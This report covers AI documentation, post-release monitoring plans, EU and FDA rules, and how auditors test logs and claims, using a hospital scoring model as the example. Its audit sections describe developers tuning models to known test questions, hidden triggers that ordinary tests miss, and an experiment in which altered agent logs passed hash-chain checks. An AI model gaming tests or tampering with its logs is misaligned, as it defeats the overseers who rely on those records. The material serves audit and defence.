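Even a good validation record goes out of date when laboratories change their equipment or hospitals treat different patients. A monitoring plan states in writing what the provider will measure after release, how often, and what result triggers action. Such plans seem to be rare in medicine. The review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a monitoring plan.

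In a plan for monitoring the missing blood results, for example, the indicator is the share of patients whom the model scores without a blood result. The data source is the log, so hospital staff have nothing extra to collect. The provider should check the indicator weekly, because a laboratory can change its software overnight.

The alarm threshold has to separate real changes from chance. An average hospital has about 96 scored patients a week. If 5% normally lack a blood result, an alarm set at 15% would go off by accident less than once a year across all 40 hospitals. The plan then has to name the person who receives the alarm and say what that person must do. A short plan for the whole system might be:

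| Indicator | Data source | Frequency | Alarm threshold | Responsible person | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients scored without a blood result | Logs from each hospital | Weekly | Above 15% (normally 5%) | Provider's data engineer | Call the laboratory and warn the wards within one working day |
| Share of patients flagged | Logs from each hospital | Monthly | Below 4% or above 12% (normally 8%) | Provider's data engineer | Compare inputs and model version with the previous month within five working days |
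| Deterioration among patients without a flag | Logs matched with hospital records, all hospitals together | Quarterly | Above 4 per 1,000 (normally 3.3) | Provider's clinical safety lead | Review 50 missed cases within a month; retrain or change the threshold if they share a cause |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | Logs matched with hospital records, each hospital | Yearly | Below 75% (contract: 85%) | Provider's clinical safety lead | Repeat the hospital's validation; suspend the scores if the result holds |
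| Subgroup results | Same records, all hospitals together | Yearly, for groups with at least 100 deteriorating patients | 10 points below the overall figure | Provider's clinical safety lead | Tell all hospitals and correct the instructions for use |
| Staff concerns | Form in the hospital's record system | Continuous | Any report of harm, or near harm, after a low score | Hospital's patient safety officer | Save the logs and tell the provider the same day |

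The last row covers failures that the other indicators would miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. A report of harm may also start a legal deadline for notifying the authorities.

A monitoring plan can include numbers and still be ambiguous. *SMART*, a documentation template for clinical AI, gives an example plan with quarterly reviews and a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or prevalence shifts by more than 10%. If 2% of patients normally deteriorate, a 10% shift could mean a rise to 2.2% or, in percentage points, to 12%. A shift of 10 percentage points would hardly ever happen. A relative shift of 10% would happen by chance in about six quarters out of ten at an average hospital, which has only 25 deteriorating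 patients a quarter, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. With all 40 hospitals combined, the same relative threshold would produce a false alarm less than once a century.

### Article 72 and the missing template

The EU will require providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan once the postponed rules apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies with the AI Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems.

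The plan is part of the technical documentation, so an inspector can easily check that it exists. It is much harder to check whether the plan is any good, because Article 72 sets no indicators, frequencies or thresholds. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the article also specifies no method of analysis. The article refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" without listing what a hospital should hand over. The provider in the example needs records of who died or went to intensive care to calculate half the indicators in its plan, so its contracts with the hospitals should list those records and set a date for sending them.

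A template could have settled some of this by now. The original Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026 with a template and a list of the elements every monitoring plan must include. The July 2026 revision replaced the implementing act with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the rules for Annex III systems take effect, which leaves providers little time to set up data collection.

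The change also makes compliance harder to measure. An implementing act is binding, so a plan that omitted a listed element would have been in breach. A provider can depart from guidance and argue that its own plan is just as good, and inspectors may disagree about whether it is. The looser approach does suit a law that covers systems as different as exam marking and border control, though. Makers of medical devices and certain other regulated products can add the AI elements to the monitoring plans they already have, if the result is equally protective.

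### Planning changes in advance

Monitoring often leads to a decision to change the model, and in medicine a changed device may need new approval. If every retraining required another application, a manufacturer might leave a deteriorating model unchanged. To avoid this, US law allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that in 2022 Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to accept these plans.

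The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

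The hospital provider's plan might allow it to retrain the model once a year on newer records from the same hospitals, with the same inputs. It would set aside the latest three months of records for testing, which contain about 1,000 deteriorating patients. It could release the new version only if that version found at least as many of these patients as the old one with the same number of flags, and did no more than five points worse for any subgroup with at least 100 cases. The risk section would cover the possibility that retraining shifts all the scores, so that a threshold of 60 no longer produces one flag a day.

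The provider could not use this plan to extend the model to children. In August 2026, international regulators adopted a common document on such plans, IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the document covers medical software in general and assumes that the intended use stays the same.

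Change control plans are among the more measurable documents in AI regulation because the manufacturer commits to test criteria before knowing the results, and an inspector can check each release against them. The EU's exception for changes planned in the first assessment works similarly. But a change control plan covers only the changes a manufacturer chooses to make, so someone still has to notice that the laboratory has changed its software. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime addresses monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reported in spring 2026 that the agency still intended to finalise it.

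### When outcomes arrive late or the alerts change them

Several indicators in the sample plan depend on knowing which patients deteriorated. In principle this takes only 24 hours, but the hospitals have to extract the records and send them to the provider, which can take weeks. The plan therefore also tracks missing inputs and the share of patients flagged, which the provider can see immediately. These indicators show that something has changed, but not whether patients are worse off, and a model can fail while its inputs look normal. In hiring, it may take years to find out whether an applicant was a good choice, and nobody ever finds out about those who were rejected.

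A harder problem is that alerts that work can make the model look less accurate. Suppose the hospital from the validation example now shows staff the scores. The model still flags 80 of the 100 patients who would otherwise deteriorate, and nurses prevent deterioration in 40 of those 80. The hospital then records 60 deteriorating patients, of whom the model flagged 40. The share found appears to have fallen from 80% to 67%, below the plan's threshold of 75%, and the share of flags that prove right has fallen from 20% to 10%. The hospital might therefore suspend a model that is preventing 40 emergencies a year.

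*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reproduced this effect in simulations. An unchanged model appeared to perform worse the more often clinicians acted on its alerts and the better their treatment worked.

The distortion can also go the other way, when an alert helps create the case that appears to confirm it. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and these orders are part of their definition of sepsis. They found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests the effect was small at their sites. The hospital model is open to the same distortion, because a high score may lead a doctor to move a patient to intensive care, and an unplanned move counts as deterioration.

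The cleanest remedy is a silent trial like the one in the validation example, in which staff do not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues tested the second Epic model this way before their hospitals decided whether to use it. But a silent trial can only measure the model's performance before the alerts begin. The four health systems in the other study could not run one because they already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care.

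Hospitals could instead keep withholding the scores of a few randomly chosen patients. If all 40 hospitals did so for 5% of patients, they would have 10,000 patients a year whose care the alerts did not affect, about 200 of whom would deteriorate. That would measure the share of deteriorating patients the model flags to within about 5.5 percentage points. But the model would have flagged about 160 of the 200, and if alerts prevent half of such cases, some 80 people a year would deteriorate because their scores were withheld. This might be acceptable while nobody knows whether the alerts help, but it is very hard to justify once they are known to.

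Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction that adds back the cases the alerts prevented. The hospital knows that 60 patients deteriorated and that the model missed 20 of them. If the alerts prevented another 40 cases, the model found 80 of 100, or 80%. The hospital has to calculate the 40 from an estimate of how well the treatment works. If 400 extra patients receive an early review and each review lowers the risk of deterioration by 10 percentage points, the reviews prevent 40 cases. A hospital that wrongly put the effect at 5 points would add back only 20 cases and arrive at 75%.

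In the simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the simulations used the right causal model, and a hospital cannot fully test whether its own is right, because sicker patients may get more treatment for reasons that nobody recorded. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it would not work directly for a model that updates its scores every hour.

The paper also shows that the deterioration rate among unflagged patients needs no correction, provided the model influences care only through its alerts. Nurses do nothing different for these patients, so 20 of the 4,600 in the example deteriorate whether the alerts are on or off. The sample plan therefore tracks this rate every quarter. The rate can still rise because patients are sicker one winter, so the plan requires a review of 50 missed cases after an alarm, before anyone retrains the model.

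## How complete and accurate AI documentation is

A record can have empty fields, false entries, or true entries that don't help anyone make a decision. Most surveys of AI documentation measure only completeness (whether the provider filled in the fields), not accuracy or usefulness.

Completeness is the easiest property to measure because an inspector only has to count the filled-in fields. The hospital's validation record has ten fields, so it is 90% complete when nine are filled in, even if the empty one is "known failures".

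Measuring accuracy requires checking entries against the evidence. An auditor might compare 50 randomly chosen entries in the provider's technical file with the logs, contracts or test data. If four are wrong, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%. The auditor should also grade the errors by severity, since a wrong definition of the outcome does more damage than a wrong date.

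How useful documentation is depends on its reader. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model were arguably accurate under Epic's own definition of sepsis, but they still misled hospitals. A regulator could test a documentation file by giving it to 20 hospital buyers and asking how many flags a day their nurses would receive. If most answer incorrectly, the file is inadequate even if its entries are accurate.

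### What the transparency indexes found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

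Two researchers separately scored all 1,300 items and agreed on 89.4% of them. If they awarded points at about the final average rate, Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.78, far higher than the 0.38 of the two invented inspectors. The written definition and sample answer that came with each indicator probably contributed a lot to this agreement.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers tightened the criteria and kept only nine indicators unchanged, so part of the fall may come from the new criteria. Some of the fall reflects reduced disclosure, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computation used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they used the reports to publish facts that outsiders could not have found.

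For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing, booking or editing files with little supervision. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. In the eight fields on safety and evaluation, they found none for 135 of 240 entries, or 56%. Documentation looks more complete overall because the index also counts basic facts such as the product's name and price.

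Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one. An empty field can mean the developer ran no test or kept the results private, so Staufer and colleagues mark "none found" separately from a confirmed "none". They did not test the agents, so a false statement on a company's website would still count as information.

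### Model cards on Hugging Face

In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,000 model cards from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) cites their work as evidence that the site's documentation is representative of documentation elsewhere. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted about 1.25 million cards on the site. The cards covered 67% of its models and had a median length of 238 words.

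*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) used an open-source tool to assess 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool turns a model's page into a machine-readable record of the model's parts and documentation, then scores the record for completeness. The mean score was 54 out of 100, but 20 of the 100 points are for items the tool supplies itself, such as the record's format and serial number. The mean score for model-card content was only 19.5%.

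The model description field was filled in for 99.99% of records, but only 211 records (0.2%) had a description that went beyond placeholder text. Counting filled fields would therefore have greatly overstated how complete the documentation was.

The tool found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 records, which is hard to believe. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, and *AI Transparency Atlas* found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60 of 100 cards. If even 1% of the 97,940 cards stated an intended use, the tool should have found nearly 1,000. It probably failed to recognise such statements, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may influence which fields appear. They inspected 100 records by hand, but compared them with the tool's own score reports, not the original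 cards.

### Public summaries of medical devices

The FDA publishes summaries of AI devices it has authorised, and several research teams have coded these summaries field by field. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers extracted each summary's information on study design, efficacy, safety and bias. They separated statistical measures such as the AUC from clinical ones such as survival, time to treatment and cost. The split is sensible because a hospital cannot infer from a good AUC that its patients will do better. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers every AI device on the FDA's list up to 31 August 2024.

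Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, write that audits of these summaries have found gaps in the information on patient demographics, model development and clinical validation.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, a review of Japanese products, counted demographic data as complete only if the documents gave age, sex, and one of nationality, ethnicity or race. The reviewers coded each item as present or absent and chose not to calculate a total, which at least avoids hiding a missing item in an average.

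Veterinary AI seems to be even less well documented. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* scored commercial veterinary AI tools and weighted the results by clinical risk. Imaging tools averaged 13.1%, while generative and "ambient" tools averaged 1.8%. About 37% of imaging vendors reported a specific accuracy figure, compared with 2% of other vendors.

### The fields most often missing

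The surveys used different lists, so their totals are not comparable. The same kinds of information are missing in most of them, though:

| Information | Survey | How often present |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between training data and test data | Wan and colleagues | 0 of 13 companies |
| Code and prompts for repeating capability tests | Wan and colleagues | 2 of 13 companies |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | Wan and colleagues | 4 of 13 companies |
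| Results of the developer's own safety tests | Staufer and colleagues | 5 of 30 agents |
| Testing by an outside party | Staufer and colleagues | 3 of 30 agents |
| Datasets | Erfan and colleagues | 39% of models |
| Technical limitations | Erfan and colleagues | 17% of models |
| Safety risk assessment | Erfan and colleagues | 10% of models |
| Energy consumption | Erfan and colleagues | 0.02% of models |

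Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed how capable their models were, but only four disclosed risk results at release. Wan and colleagues think this is because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits. They suggest that copyright litigation similarly discourages companies from disclosing training data. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download does not ensure that its training data is documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. But incentives can't fully explain what companies disclose, because IBM earned every available point on data and computation.

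### Checking entries against the facts

Far fewer studies check whether the documentation is true. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested the 500 most downloaded models that sort text into positive, negative and neutral, using tweets, product reviews and financial news. About 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance in the model cards.

That percentage can only cover cards that gave a figure, and around 80% of the models lacked detailed information on the model itself, its training and its evaluation. An overstatement need not be dishonest, since models usually do worse on text that differs from the author's own test data, but it would still mislead a buyer who relied on the card.

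The audit of dataset licences also found many wrong entries, but in only one field. An easier test is to check whether a document contradicts itself, which can happen even when its authors are careful. For example, the paper on the transparency index gives Anthropic's score as 43 in one place and 46 in another, and Meta's as 28 and 31.

This evidence is too thin to give an overall error rate for AI documentation, and it provides even less information about the confidential files that only regulators see.

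### Language models as checkers and drafters

Automation could reduce the work of checking documentation. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent built on Claude 4 search the same kinds of sources as their team. For each company, on average, the agent missed information that the team had found on 8 of the 100 indicators and found information that the team had missed on 13. It did best on facts about distribution and use, which are scattered across many pages, and worst on training data and computation, where finding the answer usually requires close reading of a few documents.

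The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to judge its findings. The 8 and 13 leave out any item that both the agent and the people missed, so they are not complete error rates. Staufer and colleagues used a language model more cautiously. People wrote the entries, GPT-5.2 looked for mistakes in them, and a person then checked each suggestion and its sources.

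Drafting documentation with language models carries a different risk, because it can make a file more complete but less accurate. Kadasi and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal to generate model cards this way, which would certainly fill more fields. But if the hospital provider never recorded how it handled missing blood results, an engineer might leave that field blank, while a language model might write that the provider "excluded incomplete records" because that wording is common in such files.

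Few measured error rates exist for drafted compliance files, so a provider has little reason to trust a draft without checking it. The provider could require every sentence to link to a source record and have an engineer check a random sample of 50, as the auditor did above.

### Whether documentation changes decisions

*Learning From the Best* associates popularity on Hugging Face with features such as longer model cards, code examples and links to papers. Kadasi and colleagues also found that well-documented models tended to be popular. Neither result shows that the documentation attracted users, because a well-staffed team may both write better cards and build models that people want for other reasons.

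A model's popularity is a poor sign of its quality. Before any further training, the correlation between a model's download rank and its performance was never above 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even if good model cards attract users, they do not seem to lead them reliably to better models.

There is better evidence that scrutiny changes what developers publish. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores, the companies clarified or corrected their disclosures, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft, some of them because of the index. This doesn't show whether any of them also improved its security.

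Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether documentation helps hospital buyers choose between AI models. They could randomly assign buyers to receive either the full files for two competing models or only the sales brochures, then count how many in each group chose the model that works better on their patients. If the true shares were 70% and 50%, about 90 buyers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

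### The paperwork objection

Critics can argue that documentation duties produce polished paperwork and little else. Staufer and colleagues describe it as a weak form of "safety-washing" when companies publish broad safety frameworks but few of the test results needed to judge them. Lui and Wang suggest that FDA summaries may contain a lot of technical and procedural detail but little that readers can use, though they present this as a hypothesis that needs testing. In the transparency index, companies' answers grew longer between 2024 and 2025 while the average score fell. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary.

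The best reply is that a regulator can test a false statement and penalize the provider for it, but can't do either if the provider writes nothing. For example, if the hospital provider writes that its model flags 85% of deteriorating patients in hospitals with fewer than 200 beds, an inspector can ask for the data, repeat the calculation and impose a penalty if the claim is false.

This only works for specific entries. A provider can fill the field with "The model performs well across patient groups", and nobody could prove it false. There must also be a real chance that someone will check the entry. Suppose admitting a weakness would cost the provider €300,000 in sales, and inspectors re-test one entry in 20. In purely financial terms, lying is profitable unless the fine is above €6 million.

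To find out whether critics or supporters are right, regulators would have to re-test a random sample of entries before and after the EU's rules for Annex III systems take effect in December 2027. More surveys of completeness won't settle the question, because both sides would expect files to become fuller once the duties apply. Critics would expect the share of false or untestable entries to stay about the same, and buyers to choose no better than before. Supporters would expect errors to fall, most of all in the fields that inspectors re-test and after the first fines. Someone would need to draw the first sample during 2027, probably from hospitals and other buyers whose contracts already require a file.

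## What makes an AI system auditable and how this is tested

An AI system is auditable if a competent outsider can use the system and its records to verify claims about it. An inspector can re-test a provider's claims only if the provider has kept the evidence and is required to hand it over. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts organisational processes as part of auditability, along with technical design. That seems right, because an auditor can't use even a perfect log if nobody at the company has authority to release it.

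A system is transparent if outsiders can see information about it, whether or not they can check that information. It is explainable if people can find out why it produced a particular output. A fast pulse and low blood pressure might explain the hospital model's score of 72, but an auditor would still not know which model version produced the score or whether someone had altered the record since. A system can also be auditable without ever having been audited, and one that passed an audit last year may no longer be auditable if its provider has since deleted the evidence.

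### An open model and a secret one

Suppose a company releases a medical model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but has kept no training records. Outsiders can check a claim about the model's accuracy by running it on their own patients' data, but without those records nobody can check whether the company had permission to use the training data or whether that data included patients from the published test.

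A company can keep its model secret but store complete logs and training records and give an auditor full access to them. The auditor can then verify claims about the model's accuracy and data, even though the model is not transparent to the public. The public has to trust the auditor, and the company can withdraw access unless a law or contract guarantees it.

The open model is therefore auditable for some claims and not for others. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, defines auditability for individual claims. A claim is auditable when someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our model is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these things. The hospital provider could instead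 claim that, according to its score log and the hospitals' outcome records, version 2.3 gave a score of 60 or higher to 85% of the adult ward patients who deteriorated between January and June.

An auditor can find a claim about an AI system supported, contradicted or undecidable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that one missing field can make a rule undecidable however many events the log contains. For instance, if the log doesn't record version numbers, an auditor can't use it to check a claim about version 2.3.

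In practice, auditability depends on five conditions:

| Condition | In the hospital example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access | The auditor can query the model and read the technical file and logs | The auditor can only repeat the provider's account |
| Traceable versions | Each score carries a version number that leads to one model file and one dataset entry | The auditor may test version 2.3 when version 2.1 produced the score |
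| Reproducible tests | The provider has kept the test data, analysis code and settings | Nobody can tell an honest mistake from an invented figure |
| Trustworthy logs | Someone outside the provider can detect changed or missing entries | An embarrassing score can disappear |
| Independent auditor | The auditor has no stake in the result and chooses the sample | The provider can offer its best cases |

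An AI system is harder to audit when its provider insists on choosing the auditor or can dismiss one who finds problems, even though independence is strictly a property of the auditor.

### What each level of access lets an auditor establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that later work has built on. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box access lets the auditor examine part of the model's internals, and white-box access lets them examine all of the internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and internal test results, and can include help from the developer's staff.

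An auditor can measure a model's performance using only queries. For example, an auditor could send the hospital model 5,000 patient records and count how many deteriorating patients it flags. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access, because queries produce evidence about the actual system and work on any type of model. But queries cannot prove that a model has no failures. Even if an auditor finds none in 5,000 records, the model may fail on a combination of readings that those records do not contain.

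An auditor with access to a model's internals can rely less on luck to find failures. Gradients show how a small change in each input would shift the output, so the auditor can work towards an input that makes the model fail. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to internals, the auditor can test whether the user's politics can be inferred from the model's internal values. If they cannot, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot cannot adjust its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can retrain the model on a few examples can also check whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

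Documents and staff help an auditor find out why something went wrong. Outside researchers needed only scores and patient records to show that Epic's first sepsis model missed most cases, but the likely reason was how Epic had defined sepsis during development. Similarly, an auditor could not learn from queries alone that the hospital provider had removed from its data any patients without a blood result.

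An audit that uses only queries can measure a system's performance, but it cannot verify the technical file's claims about data, design choices and risk controls. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state what access the auditor had. Companies have argued for less access. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as testing inputs and outputs.

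### The logging duties in the AI Act

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it prescribes the log's contents only for remote biometric identification. *Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) places the same duty on deployers and requires them to cooperate with the authorities. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the retention period.

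The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is easy to measure but short for a hospital. The sample monitoring plan includes a yearly calculation of the share of deteriorating patients the system flagged. If the provider deleted each log entry after six months, it would have only half the year's scores when the calculation was due. One inspector could argue that the system's intended purpose requires keeping logs longer, but another might accept the legal minimum.

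The words "under their control" can also leave a gap. The provider may control no logs if the model runs on the hospital's computers, and the hospital may control none if it runs on the provider's servers. Somebody still has the duty to keep the logs, but an auditor who asks the wrong party will get no logs. A contract should name who keeps which log and for how long.

None of the three articles requires a log that reveals tampering, though the unfinished logging standards might. According to Zhao, the international standard was a final draft in September 2026 and the European one was awaiting approval.

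### How chained hashes reveal a changed log

A hash chain uses codes like the fingerprints in the dataset record, but the software calculates each log entry's code from the entry and the previous code, so changing one entry alters every later code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are too long for anyone to forge in practice. A toy version starts from 100 and calculates each new code by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the patient's score and keeping the last three digits.

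| Entry | Original score | Original code | Score after tampering | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, 02:10 | 72 | 772 | 72 | 772 |
| Patient B, 02:11 | 41 | 445 | 61 | 465 |
| Patient C, 02:12 | 65 | 180 | 65 | 320 |

Patient B scored 41, below the threshold of 60, and then deteriorated. Suppose someone changes the score to 61 so the model appears to have flagged the patient. If they leave the old codes in place, the auditor recalculates patient B's code, gets 465 instead of 445 and knows the entry has changed.

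A more careful person would also recalculate all the later codes, which would make the altered chain consistent. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original last code, 180, from someone the provider does not control. The hospital could store the latest code every night, which takes almost no space.

Checking and recording an AI agent's actions adds little delay. Nian and colleagues describe software that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The software added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while the language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

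### What a hash chain cannot show

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was false or incomplete. If the hospital model crashes at 02:11 and never logs patient B, the entries for patients A and C still form a valid chain.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a coding agent. They altered its harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log, so that it left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain still verified in all 28. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, also failed to record some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 runs in one set, even though the researchers ran it unmodified.

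Careful reading also misses many altered logs. The researchers made one change to each of 115 logs and asked people and language models to identify the altered ones. By majority vote, the human readers identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the untouched ones.

A second record, written outside the harness, did make it possible to detect altered logs. It captured the messages between harness and model and the programs and files the agent used. A mechanical comparison of this record with the agent's log, using rules fixed before the runs began, found 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps such a record.

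A hospital's own record system may already note each score it displays. If so, an auditor can check that every score in the hospital's records appears in the provider's log, and vice versa. Suppose the hospital displayed 5,000 scores last year and the provider logged 4,960 of them. Forty entries are missing from the log, even if its hash chain verifies. This check cannot find patients for whom neither system recorded a score, so the auditor should also compare the scores with the hospital's list of admissions.

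### Four practical tests

An auditor can test how auditable a system is by trying to use its evidence, most simply by tracing one decision. For a system that scores patients, the auditor picks a patient, finds the score in the log, and uses the logged version number to find the model file and the dataset entry. The auditor then runs that version on the logged inputs and checks whether it gives the same score.

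The auditor can also rerun a reported validation. Rerunning the hospital's silent trial requires the same 5,000 records, model version, analysis code and threshold of 60. The model should again flag 80 of the 100 deteriorating patients and raise 320 false alarms. If it flags only 74 of those patients, the provider has to find out whether the data, the model or the software has changed.

An auditor should compare a reproduced result with what a trivial method would achieve, because an exact match does not prove that the test was a good one. Zhao reran a benchmark for tools that spot AI agents with more permissions than they need, using fixed versions of all the software, and reproduced the output exactly. One set of rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, but simply flagging every agent scored 0.601.

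To test the monitoring, the auditor plants an error in a copy of one hospital's weekly data, so that no patient is affected. The auditor deletes blood results until 20 of the 96 patients (21%) have none. This exceeds the plan's alarm threshold of 15%, so the provider's engineer should receive an alarm and respond within one working day. The test is more realistic if the engineer is not told in advance, though somebody must be ready to stop a false warning from reaching the wards. Since automated monitors miss some incidents, the auditor should also submit an invented staff concern and see who responds.

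The test also needs clean data, because a monitor that raises an alarm every week would catch every planted error but be useless. One language model in Dai and colleagues' experiment caught 85% of altered logs, but also labelled 42% of the untouched ones as altered.

Finally, the auditor can name ten decisions and time how long the provider takes to deliver the inputs, score, model version, dataset entry and validation report for each. A contract might allow two working days. The slowest case matters more than the average, because a provider may produce nine files in an hour and never find the tenth. Some of the decisions should be nearly six months old, when their records are close to deletion.

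### How many decisions to check

If a system makes 200,000 decisions a year, tracing one of them successfully is little evidence that the provider can reconstruct the rest. If the provider could not reconstruct 5% of them, the chance that it could reconstruct all of 59 randomly drawn decisions would be 0.95^59, or about 4.9%. So if an auditor draws 59 decisions at random and the provider reconstructs them all, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the year's decisions cannot be reconstructed.

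To rule out a failure rate of p, an auditor needs to sample n decisions and find no failures, where n is the smallest number for which (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. For a 1% failure rate, n is 299, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Even ruling out a 1% failure rate would leave room for almost 2,000 decisions a year that cannot be reconstructed.

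The rule allows no failures. An auditor who wants to tolerate one failure and still rule out a failure rate of 5% or more must plan for 93 draws from the start. Drawing 34 more after a failure among the first 59 would give the provider a second chance to pass and reduce the confidence below 95%.

The auditor should sample decisions from the hospitals' admission lists rather than the provider's log, because a sample of log entries can't include decisions that nobody logged. Failures may also be concentrated in one place. If one of the 40 hospitals has lost all its logs, that affects 2.5% of decisions, and a random sample of 59 decisions would miss that hospital about 22% of the time. Checking a few decisions at every hospital would catch it.

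### Limits and partial remedies

The hospital model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but a language model that reads nurses' notes usually chooses its words partly at random. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends recording the exact version, the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) and the temperature (how random the choices are). Even then, different hardware can change the result, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version. The auditor can instead run the same note 100 times. If the model calls it urgent three times, the auditor knows that the logged answer "urgent" was possible, but only a trustworthy log can show that the model gave it.

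A model may also behave differently when someone tests it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, which is too strong. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Some models have hidden triggers that ordinary tests do not set off. Auditors can keep their questions secret, take them from real use and compare the answers with logs of the deployed system. But real use may contain few examples of rare but important cases. Examining the model's internals could help, although Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for interpreting them are imperfect.

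Privacy rules conflict with the need for complete logs. The hospital can replace names with codes, remove fields the auditor does not need and have the auditor work on its own premises. Yet Sidhu and colleagues warn that de-anonymisation attacks remain a concern even for data protected in this way, and the auditor may turn out to need a removed field to settle a claim. Complete logs also depend on how long suppliers keep data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they kept nothing. A hospital provider with such an agreement would have to store its own copies and would have no independent copy to check them against. Dai and colleagues checked their second record against the model company's copies of 708 calls and found that all matched, but they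 could do this only because the company had kept its copies.

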